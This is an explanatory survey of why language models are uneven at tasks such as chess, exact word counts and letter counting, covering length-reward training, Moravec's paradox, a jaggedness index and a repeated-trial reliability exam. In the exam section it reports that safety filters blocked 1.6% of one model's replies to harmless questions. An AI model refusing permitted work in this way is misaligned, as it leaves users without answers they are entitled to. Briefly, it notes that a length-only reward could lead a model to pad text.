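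The model with the lower version number sometimes played better chess. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini wrote that GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without illegal moves, while the GPT-3.5 version gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him. *Debunking the Chessboard* analyzed 878 games, most of them against the chess program Stockfish. It estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750 and found the chat version of GPT-4 much less reliable. Even the stronger model produced an illegal move in 16% of its ordinary games against Stockfish. But in most of these cases it had written "1-0", the score for a win by White, usually when it was playing Black and clearly losing, which looks more like resigning than misunderstanding the rules.

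The format of the conversation explains part of the difference. The version of GPT-3.5 that played well, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, continues whatever text it is given, so it could continue the record of a game, whereas GPT-4 had been trained to chat. Willison (2024) describes later experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the GPT-3.5 model. Showing GPT-4o three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one helped most. GPT-4o evidently had more chess ability than it showed in an ordinary chat.

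Willison also observed that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then, and thought OpenAI's selected games were the likely reason. This is circumstantial support for Karpathy, but nobody outside OpenAI has compared two versions of a model that differ only in their chess data. GPT-4's training on chess is well documented and plausibly helped, but it remains unproven that the added data caused the improvement over GPT-3.5. The example also concerns the text OpenAI selected for pretraining, so it is evidence that a laboratory's choices matter, but not that automatic checking does.

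### The objection from word counts

An automatic check is not enough to make a model good at a task. Counting letters and rows of identical symbols is easy to check, and so is writing exactly 200 words, which a one-line script can score. A model can also start a new passage at any time and write thousands with little compute, so the 200-word task meets all three of Karpathy's conditions at least as well as a difficult proof does. Yet in Xie and Lee's 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 almost never hit an exact length on an ordinary request, and even o4-mini missed more often than it succeeded.

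The objection applies to *Verifiability* only if one reads it as predicting that models will be good at every checkable task. Karpathy argues that developers can train a model on such a task, not that they have done so. His second condition, that laboratories have to care about the task, may explain why models still miscount words. Laboratories have little to gain financially from exact counts, since most people who ask for 200 words are content with 190 or 210, and those who need an exact figure can use software to count.

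Rewarding length also raises a problem that rewarding arithmetic does not. Word count is easy to check, but a passage also has to be worth reading, and a model rewarded only for word count could pad its text or stop in the middle of an argument. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a study of training for very long texts, calls fixed rules of the kind used in mathematics "generally infeasible" for open-ended writing because the quality of such writing is complex and subjective.

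The reply is reasonable but hard to check, because laboratories disclose little about which tasks they reward. One can explain any score after the fact by saying that the developer did or did not care about the task. Karpathy also weakens the other condition, that a task be verifiable, by saying that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having several models judge a piece of writing. With both conditions this loose, the theory could explain any result. Testing it requires evidence about training that does not come from the scores.

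The "strawberry" question provides a little evidence for this view. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* gives evidence that developers trained models on the question, yet models fail on close variants. We would expect this pattern if laboratories fix well-known failures one at a time. A better test is to reward a model for obeying length limits and see whether it improves.

### Training models to obey length limits

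Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a small open model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason. They took 40,000 mathematics problems and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The model then received the reward

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − produced tokens|

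A miss of 100 tokens reduces the reward by 0.03, so a correct answer offsets about 3,300 tokens of error. Even with this mild penalty, the average length error after 700 training steps was around 3% on mathematics problems, at targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Accuracy was only about one percentage point below that of a comparable model trained without length targets. More training reduced the length error further.

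The 3% figure does not measure the size of a typical miss, because answers that were too long cancel out answers that were too short in this average, as they do in LIFEBench's signed length deviation. The paper's plots show that individual lengths were also usually close to the target, but the study did not report how often the length was exactly right.

The task was also easier than writing 200 words. The model controlled the length of its private reasoning, where repetition or an extra check doesn't bother a reader. It counted tokens, which it produces one at a time, so it did not have to work out where words begin and end. *L1* shows that a reward can teach a small model to control length approximately, but not that the same method would produce exact word counts in good prose.

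Studies of ordinary writing come closer to the original question, but their rewards also tolerate near misses. *LARFT* (2026) rewards a model for its word count according to

reward = max(0, 1 − |words written − words requested| / words requested)

For a request of 200 words, a text of 198 gets a reward of 0.99 and an exact one gets 1. This gradual scoring helps a model that almost never hits the exact number, which would learn very little from an all-or-nothing reward because nearly all its attempts would score zero. But the model gains almost nothing by correcting the last word or two.

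*LongWriter-Zero* gives the full reward for length to any text within a suitable range, which a second model estimates for each request. If the range were 180 to 220 words, a text of 183 words would score as well on length as one of 200. Length, writing quality and format each make up a third of the overall reward. *ACE-RL* (2025) gives length half the weight and has another model judge whether the text meets a list of further requirements. In both cases, a model could earn a higher total reward with a less accurate length if that made the text better in other respects.

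*SciIF* (2026) gives only one example of what such training can change. Before reinforcement learning, a model asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in under 300 words went well over the limit. Afterwards, it stayed under the limit without any tools by leaving out detail and finishing sooner. However, an upper limit is much easier to obey than an exact number, and most models in LIFEBench scored above 90 out of 100 on upper limits without this training.

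These studies partly support the reply on behalf of Karpathy. Rewards do improve control of length, even in a model far smaller than the leading ones. At least one company has also trained for length when it had a financial reason to. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, adopts the rewards from *L1* because long reasoning is expensive to run. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps to match budgets of between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, and for about 100 more to stay below them. None of these results establishes how close to perfect an exact word count could get, or whether the limited tally would eventually prevent further improvement.

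The training also carried over only partly to other tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck found average length errors of 20% to 40% when they tested the model on law-school admission questions, graduate-level science and general knowledge instead of mathematics. The model still followed the instruction to some degree, but the largest errors came when it had a large budget for questions that needed little thought. Xu and Ma found a worse result in 2024, when training Llama 3 to count one letter made it less accurate at counting all the letters in a word. A laboratory that wanted exact lengths in stories, summaries and letters would probably have to reward them in many kinds of writing, which is more work than the one-line check suggests.

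## The view that human difficulty is the wrong yardstick

A fourth view holds that it is a mistake to judge a model's abilities by what people find difficult. "Easy" and "hard" describe how much effort a task takes a person, and there is no reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for a system with a different structure and history. For example, a person who can prove a theorem can usually write 200 words and stop, and one who can count the words in a letter can also count them in a story. On this view, a model might need separate training for each of these tasks. Its abilities may look uneven to people even if they follow an order of their own.

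The term "jagged" describes AI abilities by comparison with human ones, which partly supports this view. One of the people who coined "jagged frontier" explains in *The Shape of AI* that the term described abilities that "didn't map very well to our human intuition" about difficulty. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept".

### Why seeing feels easy

The argument goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

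Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and that evolution explains why people thought the opposite. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of humans and their ancestors depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at it. Nobody admires the skill because every person and most animals have it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people are bad at it, but until recently nothing else could do it better. His example was William Shanks, who spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and published the result in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits as a test.

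Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put rough numbers on the difference. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from the retina gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Yet by his estimate, a person doing general calculation manages less than one. The scaling is crude, but even if it were off by a factor of a thousand, the gap between what the brain does well and what it does badly would still be enormous.

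On this account, human abilities are uneven, while a computer's potential is the same for every task because it can in principle run any program. Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood covering this landscape.

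Language models do not fit this picture well. Counting belongs in Moravec's lowlands, among the tasks computers mastered first, yet a model that can prove theorems may still miscount a row of a's. A network also lacks the full potential of the computer it runs on unless it has a code tool. Moravec's general point that human effort is a poor measure of what a task demands still holds, but his ranking of tasks implies that machines should have no trouble counting.

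Even for older systems, the ranking is less well established than its fame suggests. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for people and machines alike, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but AI researchers find neither very interesting. Leaving out such cases leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people seems easy for machines, and vice versa. Stories about language models are selected in a similar way. A model that proves a theorem and miscounts the r's in "strawberry" gets attention, while one that summarises a report and spells the names in it correctly does not.

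The essay also casts doubt on the evolutionary explanation. Object recognition was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning made them much better at it around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a narrower version, in which a skill should be hard for machines to replicate if it is old and being better at it made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Age alone is not enough. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than they do. Erdil also rejects the idea that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines, because he thinks brains and artificial networks work on similar principles. If he is right, human difficulty is still a guide to machine difficulty, though a distorted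 one.

### Steps that people don't notice

A test can contain a step that is easy for people but that a model fails. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.) Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave the models puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can glance back at the alphabet.

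If Webb and colleagues are right, people mistook a counting failure for a reasoning failure. Their argument defends a model's ability to reason but not its ability to count, which is a large part of the task when someone asks for 200 words.

Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between people and models. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

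Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for applying human standards to a model without good reason. They respond to the objection that no other yardstick is available, since language models learned from human writing and humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They answer that research has to start from human abilities, but should treat them as a template and be ready to revise it. A model that adds numbers by a general method can add, even if the method is unfamiliar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also counts it as anthropocentric bias to hold models to standards that people would not meet either.

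However, some unevenness remains even when models are not compared with people. GPT-4's performance gap between rot-13 and rot-12 does not depend on what people find hard, and neither does the failure of Bhatia's puzzle solver on almost solved boards.

A defender can fairly reply that the order lies in the training data. But then the training data explain the failure, and the view about yardsticks explains only why it surprises people.

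### Measuring the distance from people

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They first express a model's score on each task as a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average, so a z of 1 means that the model is one typical human spread above it. Some models would be so far above people on some tasks that one score would swamp the rest. The proposal therefore clips every z at a limit C, for example 3:

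z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The list of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list,

J = √( sum of (z′ − average z′)² / N )

where N is the number of tasks. A profile that is equally far from people everywhere has an index of 0, and the index can't exceed C.

The worked example uses two Gemini models from 2025. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a 15-question American competition for school students who did well in an earlier round. The visual test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

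| Model and task | Model's score | Human average | Human spread | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 13.20 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, the calculation is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. No score reaches the limit of 3, so clipping changes nothing. With only two tasks, the index is simply half the gap between them:

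Gemini 2.5 Pro: (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro: (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91

By this measure the newer model is better, with an average z of 1.38 instead of 0.49, and smoother. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. Two tasks are too few to show that Gemini was becoming less uneven, let alone language models in general.

The mathematics test also left Gemini 3 Pro little room to improve, while its visual score could still rise a lot. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would count as somewhat jagged, with an index of 0.47, because full marks give a z of 2.50 in mathematics but only 1.57 in visual reasoning.

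### How much the index depends on the set-up

The two human averages in the example describe very different groups. The mathematics figures come from students who had qualified for a difficult competition. The visual figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which paid online workers to try about five puzzles each. Most ordinary adults would probably solve very few of the 15 mathematics problems, so if the models were compared with them instead, both models would reach the limit of 3. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

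The visual figures also use the wrong kind of variation. LeGris and colleagues calculated what share of people solved each of 400 puzzles, and the 22.8% measures how much that share varied from puzzle to puzzle. The formula needs the variation from person to person, so the 22.8% can't support Morris and colleagues' reading of a z of −1.02 as roughly the bottom 16% of people. People differed a great deal, with 33.8% solving every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solving none. Scores distributed like that have a standard deviation of at least 33 percentage points, wherever the remaining people fall. Part of this spread is luck, because each person tried only five puzzles, so 33 is not an ideal figure either. Using it would reduce the apparent smoothing from 0.60 to 0.37.

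People reached the 64.2% average with three tries at each puzzle and feedback on whether each try was right. On their first try they averaged 47.8%, and comparing each model with that figure instead narrows its gap between the two tasks.

The choice of tasks can even reverse the result. For example, we could add a letter-counting test on which people average 99% with a spread of 2 points and both models score 90%. These figures are invented, but they resemble a task that nearly everyone finds easy. Each model's z is (90 − 99) / 2 = −4.5, clipped to −3. The newer model is now rated the more jagged of the two, although neither has got worse at anything.

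| Change to the example | Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adults as the baseline in mathematics | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Spread of 33 points in visual reasoning | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| People's first tries only in visual reasoning | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Invented letter-counting test added | 2.05 | 2.19 |

Clipping hides progress on the added test. A model that counted correctly 60% of the time would get the same −3 as one that counted correctly 90% of the time, and the score would start to rise only above 93%. Without clipping, though, a single easy task could dominate the index.

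Erdil's essay suggests why easy tasks cause this trouble. People tend to judge a task easy when everyone performs it about equally well, and they judge chess hard because the best players are much better than the rest. The formula divides by this variation, so a small shortfall on a task that everyone can do counts as much as a huge one on a task where people differ widely. Because the index depends on the human sense of what is easy, it cannot show whether a model's abilities are orderly when judged apart from human difficulty.

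No neutral list of tasks would settle the matter. Morris and colleagues discuss basing a list on mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, on practical skills such as writing and programming, or on what people use models for. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities usually have ten to twenty headings, while a European catalogue of job skills has about 14,000. Counting words exactly might not show up in the psychologists' lists and might be a tiny fraction of the European catalogue.

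A later proposal from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these problems. It would compare models with the same group on every task, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and models would get the same instructions, examples and tools, and the models would not have seen the tasks before. A model's score would be the percentage of people it outperforms, which needs no clipping. But if nearly every adult counts letters almost perfectly, models that are right 60% and 90% of the time would both score near the bottom. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, so it is not yet clear what a real model's profile would look like.

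### What people entrust to a model

The practical reply to this view is that people have to predict how well a model will do when deciding which work to hand over, because checking every answer would use up much of the time saved. An order of difficulty specific to models doesn't help users who don't know it. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), prediction is hard because a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar, and small changes in wording or format can make the difference.

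The consultants in Dell'Acqua's experiment had this problem with the business case, and those who used GPT-4 did worse on it than those who worked without it. Morris and colleagues warn that impressive results in one area can lead users to overestimate a model's weakest abilities. They suggest showing people a model's profile, or having the model decline a task it does badly and recommend another model, though they admit this information might confuse users.

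A pocket calculator has a far more uneven profile than any chatbot, but it rarely misleads anyone, because people know what it is for. The harm comes from wrong expectations, which the jaggedness index does not measure. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive. Studies of what people expect from a model address the problem more directly.

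For some tasks, what people need also sets the standard. A magazine editor with room for 200 words needs a text that fits, even if the request may be unnatural for a system that writes in tokens. Burnell and colleagues similarly accept that anyone who plans to use a model for a particular job should test it on that job, whatever its profile of mental abilities.

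## Whether the ability is absent or used unreliably

A model that gives a wrong answer may be unable to do the task, or able to do it only some of the time. The explanations predict different patterns of error. A model that only lacks working space should succeed once it has room to think. One that counts with a limited tally should be right nearly every time on short rows and wrong nearly every time on long ones, with or without thinking. If training has made a familiar answer too likely, the model should repeat the same mistake on the same question. One try per question cannot separate these cases, because a model that is right on half its tries gets the same score as one that is always right on half the questions.

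In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026) asked each model every question six times. The exam has 544 questions, 316 with pictures and 228 with text only, grouped in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (the answer is four).

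### How the researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts about models failing at simple things, and sorted a pilot set of 500 questions into 23 basic skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept only those that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. Next they wrote four variants of each question, and each variant also had to make at least one model fail, from a panel now expanded to seven. This left 315 families of questions.

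Four people then tried each original question with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators, code, web search or word counters, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question, and another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous pictures or wrong answer keys. Finally, they removed one variant from each remaining family. On the 136 original questions that remained, 90.8% of people's answers were right.

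The models had no tools and answered in a single turn. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each answer with the key. A check of the answers it marked wrong found that only about 3% might deserve credit, but Kelly and colleagues describe no such check of the answers it marked right. This could matter for some text questions, because the grading instructions give a reply of exactly ten words as an example of a rule to verify, and the grading model may miscount those words too.

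### At least one success, or no failures

The exam uses two measures that pull apart when a model is inconsistent. Suppose a model gets c of its n tries right, and we pick k of those tries at random. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

is the probability that at least one of the k tries is correct, and

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

is the probability that all k are correct. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

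A model that answers correctly on five of six tries has a pass@1 of 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because there are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries and, with only one wrong try, every choice includes a correct answer. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because only five of those choices leave out the wrong try.

| Correct tries out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
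| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

Kelly and colleagues multiply a family's four pass^4 values to get family pass^4, the chance that a model gets 16 tries right in a row, four on each question. A single wrong answer lowers it to 33%, and one wrong answer on each of two questions lowers it to 11%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged only 86%.

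| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

At the highest thinking setting tested, the 18 models in the main comparison scored between 18.6% and 92.4% on family pass^4, but every one scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries. Kelly and colleagues conclude from this that when leading models fail elementary tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability.

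One success in 16 is too little evidence for that conclusion. A model gets 100% on a family if it solves one of the four questions on half its tries, even if it always fails the other three. The scores for single questions are more informative and suggest that some failures are permanent.

No one knows how people would do on family pass^4, because each person tried a question only once. People find these questions easy, but they scored 90.8% on the original ones, which is lower than the one-try score of each of the 12 best models on the full exam.

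### Fixed errors and random slips

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of error, it would have got all 16 tries right in about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated on a few questions. The published rates fit only if it got 11 questions wrong on all six tries. Those questions account for 66 of its 73 wrong answers, so the model rarely makes random errors.

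By contrast, GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more of the questions at least once but was less consistent on the ones it could solve. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

A consistent error on one question doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the skill. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one question and solved the other three on every try. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions was 93.8%. Its family pass^4 would be 77.4% (0.938 to the power of 4) if failures within a family were unrelated, and 93.8% if the questions in a family always failed together. The actual figure was 80.5%, much closer to the result expected from unrelated failures.

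However, different models tended to fail the same question. At least two of the 18 models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for at least half of the failed tries. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 tries, while all 18 models failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. Unrelated slips would not concentrate on one question like this across models from three companies. Either something about that variant is hard for them all, or the question has a flaw that the researchers' checks missed. The human results can't show which, because people tried only the original questions.

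Research on small models shows that a model can be able to count and still give the same wrong answer every time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, asking them to count the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times. Three failed, each repeating its own wrong answer. For example, Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Two of the three answered correctly when commas separated the words.

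In all five models, a simple statistical readout could recover the right count from the internal signals, even in the layers where the wrong answer appeared. In the failing models, one block of the network, 85% to 93% of the way through, replaced the right count with the wrong number. Switching that block off changed the answer, so it plays a part in the error. The readout is weaker evidence, because a list of identical words gets longer as the count rises, and the readout may have detected the list's length instead of the count. Venkatesh had the models always choose the most probable token, which guarantees the same answer each time, so the experiment could not measure random slips. But it shows how a model could fail one version of a question on every try and pass another version every time, as often happened in the exam.

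### What the models got wrong

Mistakes in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In 173 of 303 counting errors, the model was off by one or had a single element wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, although it was one of the models tested. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

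In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. McCoy and colleagues would expect such errors from a system that favours common answers. The clearest cases of an ability used unreliably came from simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132 errors on these tasks, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different answer. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors.

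Some failures were unrelated to ability. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's replies, although the questions were harmless. Counting these replies as correct would raise the model's family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. The increase is larger than 1.6 points because one blocked reply can make a whole family count as failed.

Different questions were hard for people and models. On the 315 original questions, before the human filter, people were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The reverse was true of the models, which scored 98% on the mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower skills, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Three of the four people also added or missed a letter when listing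 the capital letters in a sentence.

This reversal is good evidence that how hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models, at least among questions like these. It does not explain why the models perceive images poorly.

### What selecting by failure does to the results

Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that their panel always answered correctly, so a score of 97% on the exam doesn't measure how often a model gets everyday questions right. The rate for simple requests is probably higher, but the exam can't show by how much. The 73% share of visual errors also depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which include a picture.

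Selection also affects the balance between fixed errors and random slips. The researchers gave five models four tries each at a new question, or 20 tries in all, and a single failure was enough for the question to qualify. If every model had a 5% chance of slipping on each try, a question would qualify with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The exam includes both kinds of failure but is biased towards consistent failures, because a question that one of the models always failed would be certain to qualify. Each kind accounts for about half of the shortfall on these questions, but that is weak evidence of their proportions elsewhere.

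The researchers decided which questions to keep based on the mistakes of a panel of earlier models, including GPT-5.5. They could not have selected questions that the newest models got wrong, since 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after they had finished collecting questions. GPT-5.5 had a family pass^4 of 51.7%, against 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but some of this apparent improvement may come from the way the questions were selected.

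The 136 original questions in the final exam were also filtered by human performance. Each had to have at least three correct human answers out of four, so human accuracy on them could not have been below 75%, however hard they were. The 408 variants have no human answers.

### When more thinking helps

If a model has an ability but uses it unreliably, giving it time to check its work should help. It helped a great deal on the exam's mathematical and symbolic questions, which include sorting lists, reversing or editing strings, and following strict rules about the form of an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 on these questions rose from 55.1% at its low thinking setting to 97.5% at its high setting. It rose by only about three points on visual questions.

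| Model | Symbolic, low | Symbolic, highest | Visual, low | Visual, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

The measure makes the gains look larger than they would on single tries. A model with an independent 3.7% chance of error on each try would get 16 right in a row only 55% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore have been right on most single tries even at the low setting.

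Models also differ in how much they think at the low setting. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 thinking tokens per question at low and 6,616 at high. Gemini 4 Neon averaged 787 at low, which may be why it gained so little. With no thinking tokens, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2.2% on the symbolic questions, compared with 56.5% at low and 69.6% at high. The first stretch of thinking seems to matter most, as one would expect if the models mainly lack space to write intermediate steps.

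By contrast, Dai and Fan found that the median gain from reasoning was zero when models counted rows of identical symbols. Half of their 77 models changed by between a loss of three items and a gain of seven, though seven models gained more than half their original capacity. In the first version of the study, they called the improvements "negligible", which is fair for the typical model but not for those seven.

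The two studies differ in the models they tested, the form of the answers and the material. Only the difference in material seems able to explain the conflict.

None of the exam's 12 best models took part in the counting study, so newer models might make better use of their thinking. But both studies tested two older models with less and more thinking. With more thinking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 48.6% on the symbolic families, while its counting capacity fell from 130 items to 115. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 48.6% to 66.9% on the exam, while its counting capacity fell from 445 to 404. The settings do not match exactly, since the exam used low and high thinking and Dai and Fan used none and a medium amount. Still, more thinking helped both models on the exam but not with counting. GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 might break this pattern, but nobody has yet published their counting capacities.

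Dai and Fan required models to answer with only a number, whereas the exam let them reply freely. Models could still reason before answering, and changing the form of the final answer made little difference. When seven model set-ups wrote the count in English words instead of digits, their capacity was 0.80 to 1.28 times its usual value, with a median of 1.00.

A few models ignored the restriction. In one test with thinking switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began counting in its visible reply 400 times out of 460. For a model like that, the test compares two kinds of written counting, so it provides little evidence of how much writing helps. But across the study, only 8.6% of replies broke the required format, most of them after the model had lost count, so these violations are unlikely to explain a median of zero.

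The remaining difference is the material. The exam's text questions are short enough for people to solve with pen and paper, while the rows of symbols run to hundreds of items. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only about 89 identical items but correctly copied rows of up to 448, so length alone is not the obstacle. Beyond 448, its errors came from repeating material until the copy was too long.

The items' appearance seems to matter more. Dai and Fan also tested whether models could track four objects through a series of swaps, such as "Swap the objects in B and C." Thinking improved 12 of the 13 models that they tested with and without it, and the median model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps. Thinking raised the same models' counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. On the exam, thinking also raised family pass^4 on questions about tracking moved objects by an average of 18.7 points. Each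 swap is a separate line that the model can find again, unlike one of many identical symbols.

An experiment on Gemma 4 26B supports this reading. Researchers replaced the model's internal signals for the last swap with signals from a different history. After this change, the model often gave the wrong location when it answered immediately. With thinking on, it reread the swaps and got the right answer in 38 of 39 cases. Thinking can recover a lost result if the text contains everything needed to work it out again.

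So the studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Even on the exam, thinking raised scores for counting objects in pictures by an average of only 1.9 points, the smallest gain of any skill. Miscounting in pictures probably has a different cause, since the objects have separate positions and the models often misjudged ones that were partly hidden. If a model misses one of the keys on a ring, for example, more thinking cannot correct its count.

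### An experiment that could decide

Dai and Fan's data suggest that models fail differently as the row grows. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model got at least one row right that was longer than the first it got wrong, so early errors are mostly isolated slips. When they tested ten models five more times around their limits, the limits barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 7% of capacity, though individual answers near the limit varied between runs. Well past the limit, correct answers were rare. By the exam's measures, counting would look reliable on short rows, unreliable in a narrow band and absent beyond it. But the main test asked about each length only once, so this is an inference from neighbouring lengths.

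A direct test would give the same current models rows of, say, 25 to 800 items and ask them to count each row many times without tools. Half the rows would contain identical symbols. The other half would contain the same number of different words, so that the model could use the words to keep its place. Each model would answer with no thinking, with a little and with a lot, and would have enough tokens to finish. The test would use several symbols and separators at each length, because Claude Sonnet 5's capacity depends heavily on which ones it sees.

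If the models can count but do so unreliably, pass@4 should stay high on long rows of identical symbols while pass^4 falls, and more thinking should narrow the gap between the two until it closes. The most common answer over many tries should also be correct, since random slips would scatter around the true number. If a limited tally is the obstacle, pass@4 should fall sharply too, the most common answer should often be wrong, and thinking should help only with rows of different words. If the models also fail on rows of different words, the problem would be carrying out a long procedure, whether or not they can keep their place.

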